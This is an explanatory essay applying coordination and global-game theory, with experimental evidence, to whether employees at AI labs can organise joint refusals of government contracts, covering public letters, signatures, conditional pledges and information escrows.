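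Ana, Ben, Cara and Dev will each act only if at least three people do, counting themselves. Ana is friends with Ben, Ben with Cara, Cara with Dev, and Dev with Ana, and each knows only their own threshold and their friends'. Ana therefore knows that she, Ben and Dev would all act in a group of three. But she doesn't know Cara's threshold, and Cara might be unwilling to act at all. In that case, Ben would know of only one willing person besides himself, since he has no contact with Dev, and he would stay at home. So Ana can't count on Ben, or on Dev for the same reason, and she stays at home. The other three reason the same way, so nobody acts, although each of them knows that enough people are willing.

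If Ana is friends with Cara instead of Dev, there are still four friendships, but Ana, Ben and Cara all know one another. They know one another's thresholds, and each knows that the other two do as well, so all three act. Dev, whose only friend is Cara, stays home. *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides on Chwe's 1999 article, goes through both cases person by person.

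Chwe (1996), in *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, concludes that cliques, groups in which everyone knows everyone, create the common knowledge that collective action needs. In larger networks, people join in stages. Chwe (2000), in *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks*, finds that a network helps in exactly two ways, by informing each stage about the earlier ones and by creating common knowledge within each stage. Close friendships work better when people need only a few others to join them, because friends' friends tend to know one another and small cliques form quickly. Scattered acquaintances work better when people need many others to join them, because news has to travel further.

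Chwe also thinks that older "bandwagon" models make collective action look more fragile than it is. In those models, each person watches only the people who moved before her, so if the one person willing to start alone backs out, nobody moves. But two people who each need one companion can start together if they talk. Turner's plan at Google was fragile in the way those models describe, because several people were waiting for Dean. If they had known one another's conditions, a few of them might have started without him, as long as they needed company and not Dean in particular.

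In this model, private chats between lab employees tend to produce squares, since an engineer may have ten sympathetic friends and no idea whether they know about each other. A closed internal channel is closer to a clique because members can see who reacted to a post. DeepMind staff could see the reactions to Turner's post, but OpenAI staff could not. If each company has its own channel, employees have plenty of common knowledge within each company but very little across companies. *Faulty Communication*, a paper on variations of Rubinstein's game, shows that his result still holds when more than two players meet publicly in smaller groups but never all together.

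A joint public letter is the nearest thing to a meeting of everyone, because it reaches both workforces at once, along with their managers and the government. But scattered or anonymous signatures are a poor substitute for a clique. An engineer deciding whether to turn down a task would learn more from a channel containing her nineteen teammates than from such a letter.

### What people do in experiments

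People do not reason through endless levels of belief, so Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker tested whether common knowledge affects what they do. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), they asked participants to imagine themselves as a butcher or a baker. The baker could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit that depended on the butcher making hot dogs. Some participants heard that conditions were good for hot dogs but not whether their partner had heard. Others also learned that their partner knew, or that their partner knew that they knew. In a final condition, a loudspeaker announced the news to everyone. The four experiments included 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

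Thomas gave rounded results in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015). FORRT's database of replications lists one from 2019 by Peters and colleagues, in the entry *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*.

| What the player knew | Tried to work together, 2014 | Tried to work together, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conditions | About 15% | 39% |
| That the partner knew too | About 50% | 43% |
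| That the partner knew that she knew | About 50% | 55% |
| A public announcement | About 85% | 70% |

The replication found an effect in the same direction but much smaller. The gap in cooperation between private knowledge and the loudspeaker was 31 percentage points, down from about 70. Peters and colleagues also excluded 345 participants and kept only 247, so it is hard to say how a less carefully filtered group would behave. Still, in both studies an announcement raised cooperation without any player having to promise anything, at least when the stakes were a small bonus.

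Korkmaz and colleagues tested Chwe's model on 165 people. Each was grouped with four computer programs that followed the theory, but did not know they were programs. Not taking part paid 50 units. Taking part paid 150 if enough others joined and nothing otherwise. People took part more often than the theory predicts, perhaps because they needed only a one-in-three chance of success to break even. Exchanging messages brought their choices closer to the theory's predictions. This did not always increase participation, because the theory sometimes predicted that they would stay out. Communication can therefore show people that too few of them are willing to join.

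Players faced the closest version of Rubinstein's problem in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020). Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only her own arrival time. They want to meet in the canteen, but only if both arrive before 9:00, and a mismatch carries a large penalty. Someone who arrives at 8:50 has to consider that her colleague may come at 9:00 and go straight to the office. Someone who arrives at 8:40 has to consider that her colleague may come at 8:50 and have that same worry. The same reasoning applies to every earlier arrival time, so the only completely safe plan is never to go to the canteen.

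Almost nobody followed that plan. The 802 participants went to the canteen about 90 percent of the time when they arrived at 8:40 and about half the time when they arrived at 8:50. The 680 who played online for money kept $2.36 of a $10 bonus on average, though both players in a pair could have kept $9.80 by always choosing the office. When asked which arrival time would be safe, fewer than 4 percent said none was.

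People evidently do not need infinitely many confirmations before they act. In Bolander and colleagues' experiment, pairs who both arrived before 8:50 met in the canteen more than 80 percent of the time, so they were mostly right to trust each other. A few rounds of "are you in?" would therefore probably get some engineers to act where Rubinstein's players would not. But people also acted confidently on knowledge that was too shallow to justify their confidence, and they kept doing so after losing money. An organiser who relies on this willingness to act will sometimes lead people into refusing alone.

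De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, suggest that people with limited minds manage common knowledge by following two or three levels of belief and otherwise treating a publicly witnessed event as simply "out there". In their second study, 57 people watched cartoons of two security guards who saw a coffee spill. When the guards could see each other, 89.5 percent of viewers accepted that the guards shared beliefs about beliefs to any depth, compared with 17.5 percent when each guard watched from a hidden spot. The samples are small, but the results support the view that people infer common knowledge mainly from visibly seeing something together.

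### Hidden majorities

So far the engineers have been honest with anyone who asked. The economist Timur Kuran studied what happens when people are not, and used the term preference falsification for publicly expressing a view one does not hold, because one's real view seems unpopular or risky. Suppose fifteen of the twenty engineers dislike the project, but all twenty nod when the manager presents it. Each objector sees nineteen colleagues nodding and concludes that she is nearly alone, so she nods at the next meeting too, which misleads the other fourteen. Psychologists call the result pluralistic ignorance. De Freitas and colleagues give the example of a regime that nobody supports but everyone thinks everyone else does.

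Kuran used this idea to explain why the fall of communist governments in Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including the governments' opponents. A hidden majority can surface quickly because once a few people speak out, those who needed only a few others to go first join them, and each person who joins makes it safer for the next.

A letter can start this process, but only if the majority exists, and a low signature count is hard to interpret. The Google employees who did not sign in February included people who disagreed, were afraid or had never heard of the letter. An executive could easily take the low count as proof that few employees cared. Asking colleagues does not settle whether a majority exists either. Barbera and Jackson (2019), in *A Model of Protests, Revolution, and Information*, point out that people tend to meet others with similar preferences, which weakens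 what they learn from those conversations. An engineer who finds that everyone at her lunch table agrees has mostly learned about that group, not about the rest of the company.

### Do lab employees lack common knowledge, or agreement?

In 2025 this became a practical dispute on an online forum that many AI safety researchers read. Two writers addressed lab employees who feared that the race to build superhuman AI could end in human extinction and who would prefer an international ban. They asked these employees to say so publicly, even if they kept working at the labs. They argued that silence was blocking coordination, because nobody would risk a joint halt without common knowledge that others wanted one. They added that a public statement would be credible precisely because the speaker would lose something by making it.

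A safety researcher at Google DeepMind disagreed with the diagnosis. He argued that many employees were silent because they did not favour a ban or thought that no government would adopt a workable one. He would have been shocked if more than fifty lab employees, out of thousands, had come forward. He also expected public statements to go unnoticed or to annoy senior managers, whom safety staff needed to persuade on other matters, and he preferred to argue internally. An OpenAI employee also opposed a ban but defended colleagues' freedom to call for one.

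Critics of this position blamed the company's own habits for the silence. Someone who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind recalled a vague fear of speaking publicly, even when losing the OpenAI job would hardly have mattered, and thought most people in such places were watching one another instead of acting on their own judgement. This fits pluralistic ignorance fairly well. Others argued that a dozen respected people in one lab could change what colleagues felt able to say, and that politicians noticed when experts who warned of danger never asked for a halt.

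An anonymous poll could tell the two explanations apart. It would ask employees whether they would support or join a refusal if a given number of colleagues did, and how many colleagues they thought would say yes. If many said yes but guessed that few others would, they would lack common knowledge of that support. If few said yes, publicity would only confirm the lack of support. Nobody in the debate had such figures. The replies showed real disagreement, but people who answer a forum post are not a random sample of lab staff.

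On the available evidence, the DeepMind researcher was probably right about a ban in 2025. The most popular reply came from a lab employee who said it was very bad to race towards superintelligence before anyone knew how to make it safe, and who wished people could coordinate to avoid this. The DeepMind researcher pointed out that someone who opposed any government ban could still agree with that. Common knowledge that everyone agrees with a sentence helps little if people mean different things by it. The demand of February 2026 was much more specific, and hundreds of people signed it within two days, which suggests that lack of agreement was less of an obstacle then.

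One contribution came from a researcher who worked on improving models at Anthropic, thought a worldwide moratorium would be a large improvement, and often said so to colleagues with little social penalty. The researcher would probably have quit if large fractions of staff at the other labs had felt the same way and the rival labs would not have carried on regardless, but neither condition seemed true. A public letter can help a good deal with the first condition, but it gives the researcher little reason to believe that rivals would stop.

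## How large a coalition is needed when nobody knows how hard the government will push?

In the examples so far, everyone knew that winning required either both labs or at least thirteen of twenty engineers to refuse. In February 2026, nobody at Google or OpenAI knew how many refusals would be enough. Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other vendors, and employees could only guess whether Hegseth would hold out if Google also refused, or if half of OpenAI's engineers stopped work on the contract. Their guesses differed slightly because they had heard different things from colleagues and contacts.

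Economists use the term "global game" for a coordination game like this one, in which each player has slightly different private information about the underlying situation. The theory often allows two outcomes when everyone knows exactly how hard the government will push, but only one, determined by the payoffs, when everyone is slightly unsure.

### Two labs, slightly unsure

Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, studied games in which two players each have two choices and observe the payoffs with small errors. They proved that as the errors shrink towards zero, both players end up making the "risk-dominant" choice. In a symmetric game, this is the choice with the higher expected payoff for someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to choose either option.

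In the two-lab game, a 50% chance that the other lab will refuse is not enough to make refusing worthwhile. Both labs therefore comply, although each is almost certain that refusing together would give them both a payoff of 3. They would both refuse if the penalty for refusing alone were smaller than 3.

### From two labs to a workforce

*Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) applies the idea to a crowd of speculators deciding whether to bet against a currency that a government holds at a fixed exchange rate. Defending the rate costs the government more when more speculators attack and when the economy is weaker. After seeing how many have attacked, the government abandons the rate if defending it would cost more than the rate is worth to it. A department that insists on "any lawful use" while workers decide whether to build the system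 is in a similar position.

*Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) uses a simpler version in which a single number, *s*, represents the government's strength. It is the smallest share of workers whose refusal the government cannot withstand, so if *s* is 0.3, the government drops its demand once 30 percent refuse. *s* might be low if the department has no good substitute for these workers' product, and high if it has several. As before, a worker who refuses gains *G* if the refusal succeeds and loses *L* if it fails, so her threshold probability, now written *t*, is *L*/(*G* + *L*).

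If everyone knew *s*, refusing would be safe when *s* was at or below 0, because the government would give up unprompted. If *s* was above 1, the government could outlast a refusal by the whole workforce, so nobody should try. Between 0 and 1, everyone refusing and nobody refusing would both be stable outcomes. Morris and Shin describe a currency in this middle range as "ripe for attack". They note that the Mexican peso had probably been ripe for about a year before its crisis in the 1990s, and the European exchange rate system for at least two years. A theory with two stable outcomes could not explain why the attacks came when they did.

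### Deriving the cutoff

Suppose that each worker has a private estimate of *s*, equal to the true value plus her own random error, and that beforehand every value of *s* seems equally likely. A higher estimate suggests a tougher government, so each worker refuses only if her estimate is at or below a shared cutoff *x*\*. Let *s*\* be the highest value of *s* at which refusal succeeds when everyone follows this rule.

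1. When the true value is exactly *s*\*, the share of workers who refuse must also be exactly *s*\*. If more refused, the refusal would still succeed against a slightly tougher government, and if fewer did, it would fail. A worker refuses when her estimate is at or below *x*\*, which happens when her error is at most *x*\* − *s*\*. So the probability of an error that small is *s*\*.
2. A worker whose estimate is exactly *x*\* must be indifferent between refusing and complying, so she must put the chance of success at exactly *t*. Refusal succeeds if the true value is at or below *s*\*, which, given her estimate, means that her error is at least *x*\* − *s*\*. So the probability of an error that large is *t*.
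3. Her error is either below *x*\* − *s*\* or above it, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Therefore *s*\* = 1 − *t*, which equals *G*/(*G* + *L*).

The size of the errors has dropped out. Intuitively, this is because a worker on the borderline has no idea whether she is more or less pessimistic than her colleagues, so any share of them, from none to all, seems equally likely to refuse. The chance that this share reaches *s*\* is 1 − *s*\*, and she is indifferent when that chance equals *t*. *Global Games*, a survey of the field by Morris and Shin (2000), calls such beliefs "Laplacian", after Laplace, who recommended treating unknown events as equally likely. It shows that in a wide class of these games, someone who started from this belief would make the right choice without thinking about what others think she thinks.

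With *G* = 3 and *L* = 4, the threshold probability is 4/7 and the cutoff *s*\* is 3/7, or about 43 percent. If the errors in workers' estimates are spread evenly between 10 points too low and 10 points too high, workers refuse when their estimate is at or below 41.4 percent.

| Share needed to beat the government | Share who refuse | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 82% | Succeeds |
| 40% | 57% | Succeeds |
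| 45% | 32% | Fails |
| 50% | 7% | Fails |
| 55% | 0% | Fails |

Refusal collapses between 40 and 45 percent, a difference too small for any of these workers to detect on her own. The drop would be steeper if their errors were smaller. An observer who saw a large refusal succeed one year and almost nobody refuse the next might attribute the difference to a change of mood, when in fact the government's position had shifted by a few points.

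No other outcome is possible, by an argument like the one in Rubinstein's email game. A worker whose estimate is slightly below zero will refuse whatever the others do, because she thinks the government will probably fold by itself. Her colleagues know that such workers will refuse, and these refusals alone are enough to succeed whenever *s* is below about 7 percent. That makes refusing worthwhile for workers with slightly higher estimates, so refusal must succeed up to 13 percent, then 18, and so on. A similar chain runs downward. Workers who think the government could probably outlast everyone will comply, so refusal cannot succeed when *s* is above 90 percent, then 83, then 76, and so on. The two chains meet at 3/7.

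### Refusals that would win but never happen

When *s* is between 43 and 100 percent, the workers would win if they all refused, but if their estimates of *s* contain small errors, almost none of them refuse. Suppose *s* is actually 60 percent. Every estimate is then between 50 and 70 percent, so every worker knows that a joint refusal would succeed. Each still complies, and is right to, because nobody else will refuse.

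The twenty engineers from the earlier example fall into this gap, since the thirteen they need make up 65 percent of the group. Suppose an engineer on the borderline thinks that any number of her nineteen colleagues, from zero to nineteen, is equally likely to refuse. Twelve or more refuse with her in eight of the twenty possible cases, which gives her a 40 percent chance of success, less than the 57 percent she needs.

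A legal defence fund could change her mind. If it covered enough of her losses to cut *L* from 4 to 1, her threshold probability would fall to 1/4, the cutoff would rise from 3/7 to 3/4, and the twenty engineers would refuse. In cases like theirs, where the fund leads workers to refuse and the refusal succeeds, it would have little to pay because nobody suffers the loss it insures against. But it would have to be large enough for workers to believe it could pay if the refusal failed, and it would not help a group that needed 80 percent, which is above the new cutoff.

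Only the ratio of *G* to *L* matters in the formula, so quadrupling what workers gain from success would have the same effect as cutting their loss to a quarter. If the government instead raised the penalty from 4 to 12, the cutoff would fall to 20 percent, and refusals that needed between 20 and 43 percent of the workforce would stop happening.

The formula treats all workers as equally important. Turner would have disputed this, since he built his plan around Jeff Dean. Morris and Shin's survey describes a currency model with one large speculator and many small ones. The outcome depends on how well informed the large speculator is compared with the others, so the simple cutoff no longer applies. A company with the best model, or an irreplaceable engineer, may matter in a similar way.

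### What a strong public letter changes

So far the workers have had only private signals, each seen by one person. A leaked contract, a news report or an open letter can also act as a public signal, which everyone sees and knows that everyone sees. Angeletos and Werning, in *Crises and Prices*, analyse what happens when workers have both. Economists measure a signal's accuracy by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its typical error (strictly, its standard deviation). When the errors follow a bell curve, the game is certain to have a single outcome only if

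public precision / √(private precision) ≤ √(2π) ≈ 2.5.

Suppose that private estimates of *s* are typically off by 10 points, or 0.1. Private precision is then 100, and its square root is 10, so a single outcome is guaranteed only if public precision is at most about 25. The public signal must therefore typically be off by at least 20 points, about twice as much as each worker's own estimate.

A vague public signal moves the cutoff without creating a second outcome. If the signal's typical error is 30 points and it suggests that 20 percent would be enough to beat the government, solving Angeletos and Werning's equations for the payoffs above gives a cutoff of about 60 percent, up from 43, so refusal succeeds against tougher governments than before. If the signal suggests 70 percent, the cutoff falls to about 24 percent, and refusal fails against some governments it would otherwise have beaten.

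A sharp public signal can make two outcomes possible. Suppose its typical error is only 5 points and it puts the needed share at 50 percent. The equations then have two stable solutions. In one, refusal succeeds for almost any *s* below 100 percent, and in the other it fails for almost any *s* above zero. The workers rely mostly on the same source, so each can predict fairly well what the others believe. The borderline worker is no longer uncertain enough about her colleagues for that uncertainty to settle the outcome. She should refuse if she expects the others to treat the news as their cue to refuse, and comply if she expects them to ignore it.

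A strong public letter can thus make both mass refusal and mass compliance self-fulfilling. This helps a group stuck in the gap, because refusal becomes possible. But a group that would have refused successfully without the letter, say because the government would back down if 30 percent refused, may now coordinate on complying.

The February letter mostly reported how many people had signed, and gave little information about how much resistance the Pentagon could withstand. Angeletos and Werning also study this case, replacing the public estimate of *s* with an imperfect public count of how many people are acting. Again the game has more than one outcome if the count is accurate enough. Better private information makes multiple outcomes more likely here, because well-informed people respond more sharply to the government's real strength, and the count reveals that strength to everyone. In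 the earlier version, where the public signal had fixed accuracy, better private information had the opposite effect.

In the model's simplest illustration, a talk show invites a few randomly chosen people to announce their private estimates to everybody. If private estimates are typically off by 10 points, one honest guest is enough to allow two outcomes, because the typical error in her public estimate is half the 20-point limit. A few senior engineers could have this effect by publicly describing what they know about the department's alternatives. Signatures probably do less, because the model's count includes only people who act, and a signer has not yet refused anything.

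In these games, people also rightly give public news more weight than its content alone would justify, because they learn from it what others have heard. Morris and Shin's survey calls this the publicity multiplier, and it is largest when the game is on the verge of having two outcomes. They cite Chwe's study of Super Bowl advertising, which found that the advertisers who pay the exceptionally high price per viewer sell mainly things that people want more when others have them too, such as computers and beer. The multiplier works for governments as well. Hegseth announced Anthropic's punishment in a public post, so each employee at a rival lab knew that her colleagues had seen what could happen to a company that refused.

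### After a refusal fails

Workers also learn from failure. In the 2007 model by Angeletos and colleagues, people can try repeatedly and receive new private information over time. If the first attempt fails, everyone knows that *s* is above the first cutoff. Nobody can then believe that the government will back down on its own, the belief that started the upward chain of reasoning. From then on, it is always possible that nobody will ever try again.

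After a failed attempt, workers need new information before they will try again. The more ambitious the attempt was, the more new information they need, because the government's survival is then better evidence of its strength. After some failures, no second attempt is possible unless the government's position changes. A second wave can follow if workers initially overestimated the government's strength, so that the first wave stopped at a cutoff below 1 − *t*. If the first wave's cutoff was above 1 − *t*, better private information will not lead to another wave. Angeletos and colleagues describe quiet periods, in which no attempt is possible, alternating with tense ones, in which an attempt is possible but may not come.

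The refusal of February 2026 involved only one company. When the department cut Anthropic off, employees of its rivals learned that the government could withstand a refusal of that size, but they learned little about whether it could withstand a refusal by three companies.

### When the government sends the signal

The workers in these models guess the government's strength, so the government has a reason to influence their guesses. Hegseth's remark about other vendors may have been true, but he would have had a reason to make it even if it were false.

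In *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006), the government can raise the penalty for attacking it before anyone acts, at some loss to itself. On the simple formula this should always help, because a higher penalty lowers the cutoff. But a very weak government will not do it, because holding on is worth too little, and a very strong one does not need to, because few people will attack anyway. Raising the penalty therefore reveals that the government is of middling strength, and several outcomes become possible.

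In one equilibrium, workers ignore the threat and refuse as often as they would have without it, so the government does best not to make one. In others, a threat of a certain size makes workers back down because they expect it to make their colleagues back down. Suppose a threat costs the government 0.2, measured on the same scale as *s*. Refusal then succeeds only when *s* is below about 20 percent if workers treat the threat as a cue to comply, but the cutoff stays at 43 percent if they ignore it. The government cannot choose which of these happens, a predicament Angeletos and colleagues call a "policy trap".

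A threat can also backfire. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (2025) gives the example of a heavy police presence, from which citizens may infer that their leader fears collapse. In that model, whether tougher measures help the government depends on how precise the citizens' own information is. Employees could have read Hegseth's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act in a similar way. An engineer could reasonably have concluded that the department would not consider forcing a company to supply Claude if the alternatives were as good as Hegseth had told Amodei. That reading is speculative, and the letter's signers wrote mainly about division among the companies, not the Pentagon's lack of options.

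Governments can also manipulate the information people receive. In Edmond (2013), *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, a regime can spread propaganda that, taken at face value, makes it look stronger than it is. Citizens know this and allow for it, and the game still has only one outcome, but the regime becomes harder to overthrow if each signal is precise enough. This is probably because people rely more on signals they find reliable, so a government that can tilt everyone's signal in the same direction has more influence for the same effort. For lab employees, the signals most exposed to this come through official channels, such as a manager passing on an assurance from the Pentagon.

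### The theory in the laboratory

The best-known test of this theory is an experiment published in 2004 by the economists Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels. Groups of fifteen people chose between a safe option, worth 20 units in some rounds and 50 in others, and a risky one that stood for attacking a currency. For each decision, the computer drew a number between 10 and 90. The risky option paid that number if enough of the group chose it, and nothing otherwise. Higher numbers required fewer people. In one version, a draw of 40 required six of the fifteen. In some sessions everyone saw the exact number, while in others each person saw only a private hint within 10 of it.

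Almost everyone behaved as if they were using a cutoff, and the cutoffs rose when the safe option paid more, as the theory predicts. Groups with exact public information were about as predictable as groups with private hints, which was surprising because the theory allows several outcomes when information is public. They also chose the risky option over a wider range of numbers and earned more as a result. This is mildly encouraging for an organiser of refusals. Publicity made successful joint action more common and did not lead to mass inaction, at least among participants who could lose only part of a small payment.

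Michal Szkup and Isabel Trevino reported a clearer departure from the theory in 2020. The theory predicts that as private signals become very accurate, players settle on the risk-dominant choice, and so don't act in some cases they could win. Participants in Szkup and Trevino's experiment moved towards the best joint outcome instead. When asked, they overestimated others' willingness to act when signals were accurate and underestimated it when signals were poor. If lab employees are similar, the gap between 43 and 100 percent is narrower than the formula implies when they understand the government's position well, and wider when they understand it poorly, as they do with the terms and uses of a classified contract.

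### When a bigger crowd keeps people at home

All these models assume strategic complements, meaning that each person's refusal makes refusing more attractive to the others. A field experiment in Hong Kong found the opposite. Davide Cantoni, David Yang, Noam Yuchtman and Jane Zhang (2019) studied more than a thousand university students before the annual pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016. They asked the students whether they planned to go and how many others they expected to go, and paid them for accurate guesses. The day before the march, they told a random subset what share of the surveyed students had said they would attend, then asked all the students for their expectations again. After the march, they asked the students whether they had gone.

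The researchers chose at random which students got the information, so they could separate its effect from other differences between hopeful and gloomy students. Students who learned that more people planned to march than they had thought became less likely to go, while those who learned that fewer did became more likely to go. Economists call such choices strategic substitutes, meaning that people feel less needed the more others do.

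Later studies found mixed results. Johannes Jarke-Neuert, Grischa Perino and Henrike Schwickert ran a similar experiment with 1,510 adults in Germany's four largest cities before a climate strike in 2019. On average, each percentage-point increase in people's estimate of others' turnout reduced their own probability of taking part by 0.67 points. Anselm Hager and colleagues gave supporters of two German movements high or low official estimates of their own side's turnout. When given the higher estimate, supporters of the right-leaning movement became less willing to protest, while supporters of the left-leaning one became more willing. The researchers attributed the difference to stronger social motives on the left. But they measured intentions, which people often fail to carry out.

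The Hong Kong team, joined by Leonardo Bursztyn, also paid some students to attend the 2017 march. These students were more likely to march again a year later, but only if enough of the people around them had received the same offer. Similar students in the same city thus responded differently to numbers about strangers than to participation by friends. That seems the most useful lesson for workplaces. An engineer who reads that 600 employees have signed a letter may feel that her signature isn't needed, but she would probably feel differently if her own team had signed.

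The evidence from marches applies better to signing a letter than to refusing work. There is no particular turnout at which a march succeeds, and a legal march takes little more than an afternoon, so marchers gain little safety from greater numbers. An employee who declines an assignment may lose her job, and she is much safer if the project cannot go ahead without her and her colleagues.

### Free-riding in letters

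Free-riding does weaken workplace refusals, though, and the example of the twenty engineers shows where. Suppose now that every engineer gets 3 if the project stops, whether or not she refused, because she wants nobody to build the system. A refuser still loses 4 if the project goes ahead, and she loses 0.5 from trouble with her manager even if it stops. Thirteen refusals stop the project.

| Colleagues who refuse | She refuses | She complies |
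|---|---|---|
| Eleven or fewer | −4 | 0 |
| Exactly twelve | 2.5 | 0 |
| Thirteen or more | 2.5 | 3 |

Suppose an employee wants to refuse only if exactly twelve colleagues do. Each refusal up to the twelfth makes hers more worthwhile, but any beyond that make it unnecessary. An organiser who announces that plenty of people have already refused may therefore lose some of the people she was counting on. The organiser would do better to tell each of them, truthfully, that the group is one or two people short.

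The same problem lowers the cutoff in the larger game. A worker's choice depends only on the difference between refusing and complying, so *G* excludes any benefit of success that she would enjoy even if she complied. If that removes 2 of the 3 units, she gains only 1 from a successful refusal. Her threshold probability rises from 4/7 to 4/5, and the cutoff falls from 43 to 20 percent. This is a serious problem for refusals about surveillance or weapons, because almost everything the refusers hope to achieve goes to the public. The refuser's own gains are limited to a clear conscience, the respect of colleagues, and perhaps a stronger position at work. The 43 percent estimate is probably too high for people who care about the outcome but not much about their own part in it.

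Free-riding also makes it harder for workers to trust what they tell one another. Morris and Shin's survey describes two players who can talk before they choose whether to act, where the talk itself doesn't affect their payoffs. If each gains from the other's action only when she acts too, both can honestly report what they know, and they reach the best joint outcome. If each gains from the other's action whether or not she acts, she has a reason to encourage the other even when she plans to stay out, so the players are no longer fully honest. Signers of a letter against autonomous weapons are in this second situation. Each would like the others to refuse even if she doesn't, so a colleague has some reason to discount her confidence that the government will back down.

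## When does signing a letter or a pledge bind anyone?

Colleagues have less reason to doubt signers who sacrificed something to sign or who would lose something by going back on their word. Nearly every open letter states its signers' views, but far fewer involve any sacrifice, and hardly any commit signers to act.

### Talk, cost and commitment

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making or breaking it. Cheap talk can still inform people if the speaker has no reason to lie. Listeners learn nothing from it if the speaker would want to be believed whatever she planned to do. For example, a signer may hope that others will refuse even if she doesn't. Robert Aumann made this argument in 1990 about a game similar to the two-lab one. It also applies to Sam Altman's February 2026 memo saying that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. Altman may have been sincere,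 but OpenAI stood to gain from Anthropic's refusal either way.

A statement can be more informative when making it has a downside, as the economist Michael Spence showed in the 1970s with job applicants and their degrees. Suppose being believed is worth 2 to an engineer who will refuse, because it persuades colleagues to join, and 0.5 to one who only wants to look principled. If signing has no downside, both sign. If the downside, such as a manager's displeasure, is 1, only the engineer who will refuse signs. If it is 3, neither does. A letter that everyone can sign comfortably is therefore weak evidence that any particular signer will refuse.

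Even if signing hurts an employee's standing at work, it does not bind her. Her manager is already annoyed, and refusing the work later won't undo that, so the damage gives her no further reason to refuse.

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can make a threat more credible by making it harder for themselves to back down. Suppose an engineer threatens to resign unless her company drops a project, and the company ignores her. If she would lose 4 units by resigning and nothing by staying, she will prefer to stay. Her manager knows this, so he doesn't believe the threat. But suppose she has another job lined up, so that she would lose only 0.5 by resigning, and has publicly promised to go, so that she would lose 1 in reputation by staying. She will then prefer to resign, and her manager should believe her.

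Anonymous signers give up this advantage, because nobody can hold them to their word. Still, about half the signers of the February letter withheld their names. About a quarter did so in July 2026, when staff at several labs signed a statement that some of their own chief executives supported. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list of signers, shows 267 anonymous signatures out of 1,134. The gap is what one would expect if people hide their names when signing is risky, though the two groups worked at different mixes of companies.

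A weakness of named lists is that the few missing names stand out when nearly everyone has signed, so people may sign to avoid being among them.

### The conditional pledge

A conditional pledge takes effect only once a stated number of people have made it. Economists call it an assurance contract. Suppose the twenty engineers from the earlier examples can sign a promise to decline the work as soon as thirteen of them have signed. Thirteen refusals stop the project, a successful refuser gets 3, and a failed one loses 4. If signers keep their word, each engineer faces these payoffs:

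| Colleagues who sign | She signs | She doesn't sign |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly twelve | 3 | 0 |
| Thirteen or more | 3 | 0 |

Signing is never worse for the engineer than not signing. If the number of signers stays below the trigger, the pledge doesn't bind her and she keeps working, so she can't end up refusing alone. She also no longer has to guess whether the chance of success is above 4/7. The pledge does not prevent free-riding, since an engineer who would benefit from the project's end without signing still does better to stay out once enough others have signed. The organiser can reduce this temptation by raising the trigger, which makes each signer more likely to be essential, but then a few reluctant engineers can keep the pledge from taking effect.

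The harder problem comes after the thirteenth signature, when every signer must decide whether to keep her promise and again risks the −4. Suppose each thinks every other signer is 95 percent likely to keep her word. With exactly thirteen signers, she needs all twelve others to do so. The chance of that is 0.95¹², or about 54 percent, which is below her 57 percent threshold, so she stays at work. The others can do the same calculation, so the pledge collapses even though every signer thinks the others are reliable. With a trigger of fifteen, she needs only twelve of the other fourteen, and the chance rises to 97 percent. An organiser should therefore set the trigger a little above the number of refusals needed to stop the project.

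A deposit would also help. If a signer loses something worth 1 when she breaks her promise, refusing has to beat −1 instead of 0. The threshold probability falls to 3/7, or 43 percent, and even the group of thirteen keeps its promise. Few organisers of labour pledges have collected deposits, but a public signature is a rough substitute because it puts the signer's reputation at stake instead of her money.

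The Free State Project, a libertarian campaign in the United States, shows that most people who sign a pledge may not keep it. Its signers promised to move to New Hampshire within five years once 20,000 people had signed, which happened in February 2016. Six years later, by the campaign's own figures, a little over 6,000 had moved. That was enough to affect the state's politics, but an employer facing a pledge from engineers has reason to expect that many signers won't follow through.

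### Bonuses, escrows and ballots

People who expect a conditional pledge to fail have no reason to sign it. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy, the dominant assurance contract, in which an organiser pays signers a bonus if too few people sign. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, showed that contributing can then be each person's best choice whatever the others do. In the example in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), a contributor pays $80 towards something worth $100 to him. He gains $20 if the contract succeeds and gets his money back plus the bonus if it fails. This assumes that the contract would fail without his $80; otherwise, he could keep his money and enjoy the result anyway. Tabarrok writes in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that the bonuses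 have worked in laboratory experiments he ran with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas.

The idea works poorly for pledges to refuse work. Someone who signs a money contract only for the bonus risks owing $80 if it succeeds, but an engineer who signs a refusal pledge only for the bonus can collect it if the pledge fails and break her promise if it succeeds. Unless something enforces the promise, the bonus attracts signers who never meant to refuse.

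Signing a conditional pledge before it reaches its trigger is also risky if a manager can read the list. To solve this kind of problem, Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed in *Information Escrows* (2012) that people give sensitive information to an intermediary, who passes it on only if certain conditions are met. One of their main examples is sexual harassment, where an employee can lodge a complaint that stays sealed until someone else lodges one against the same person. For the engineers, the intermediary would hold the names and publish them all at once when the fifteenth arrived, so nobody would be named alone. A failed attempt would stay private, so it wouldn't show the employer that support was weak.

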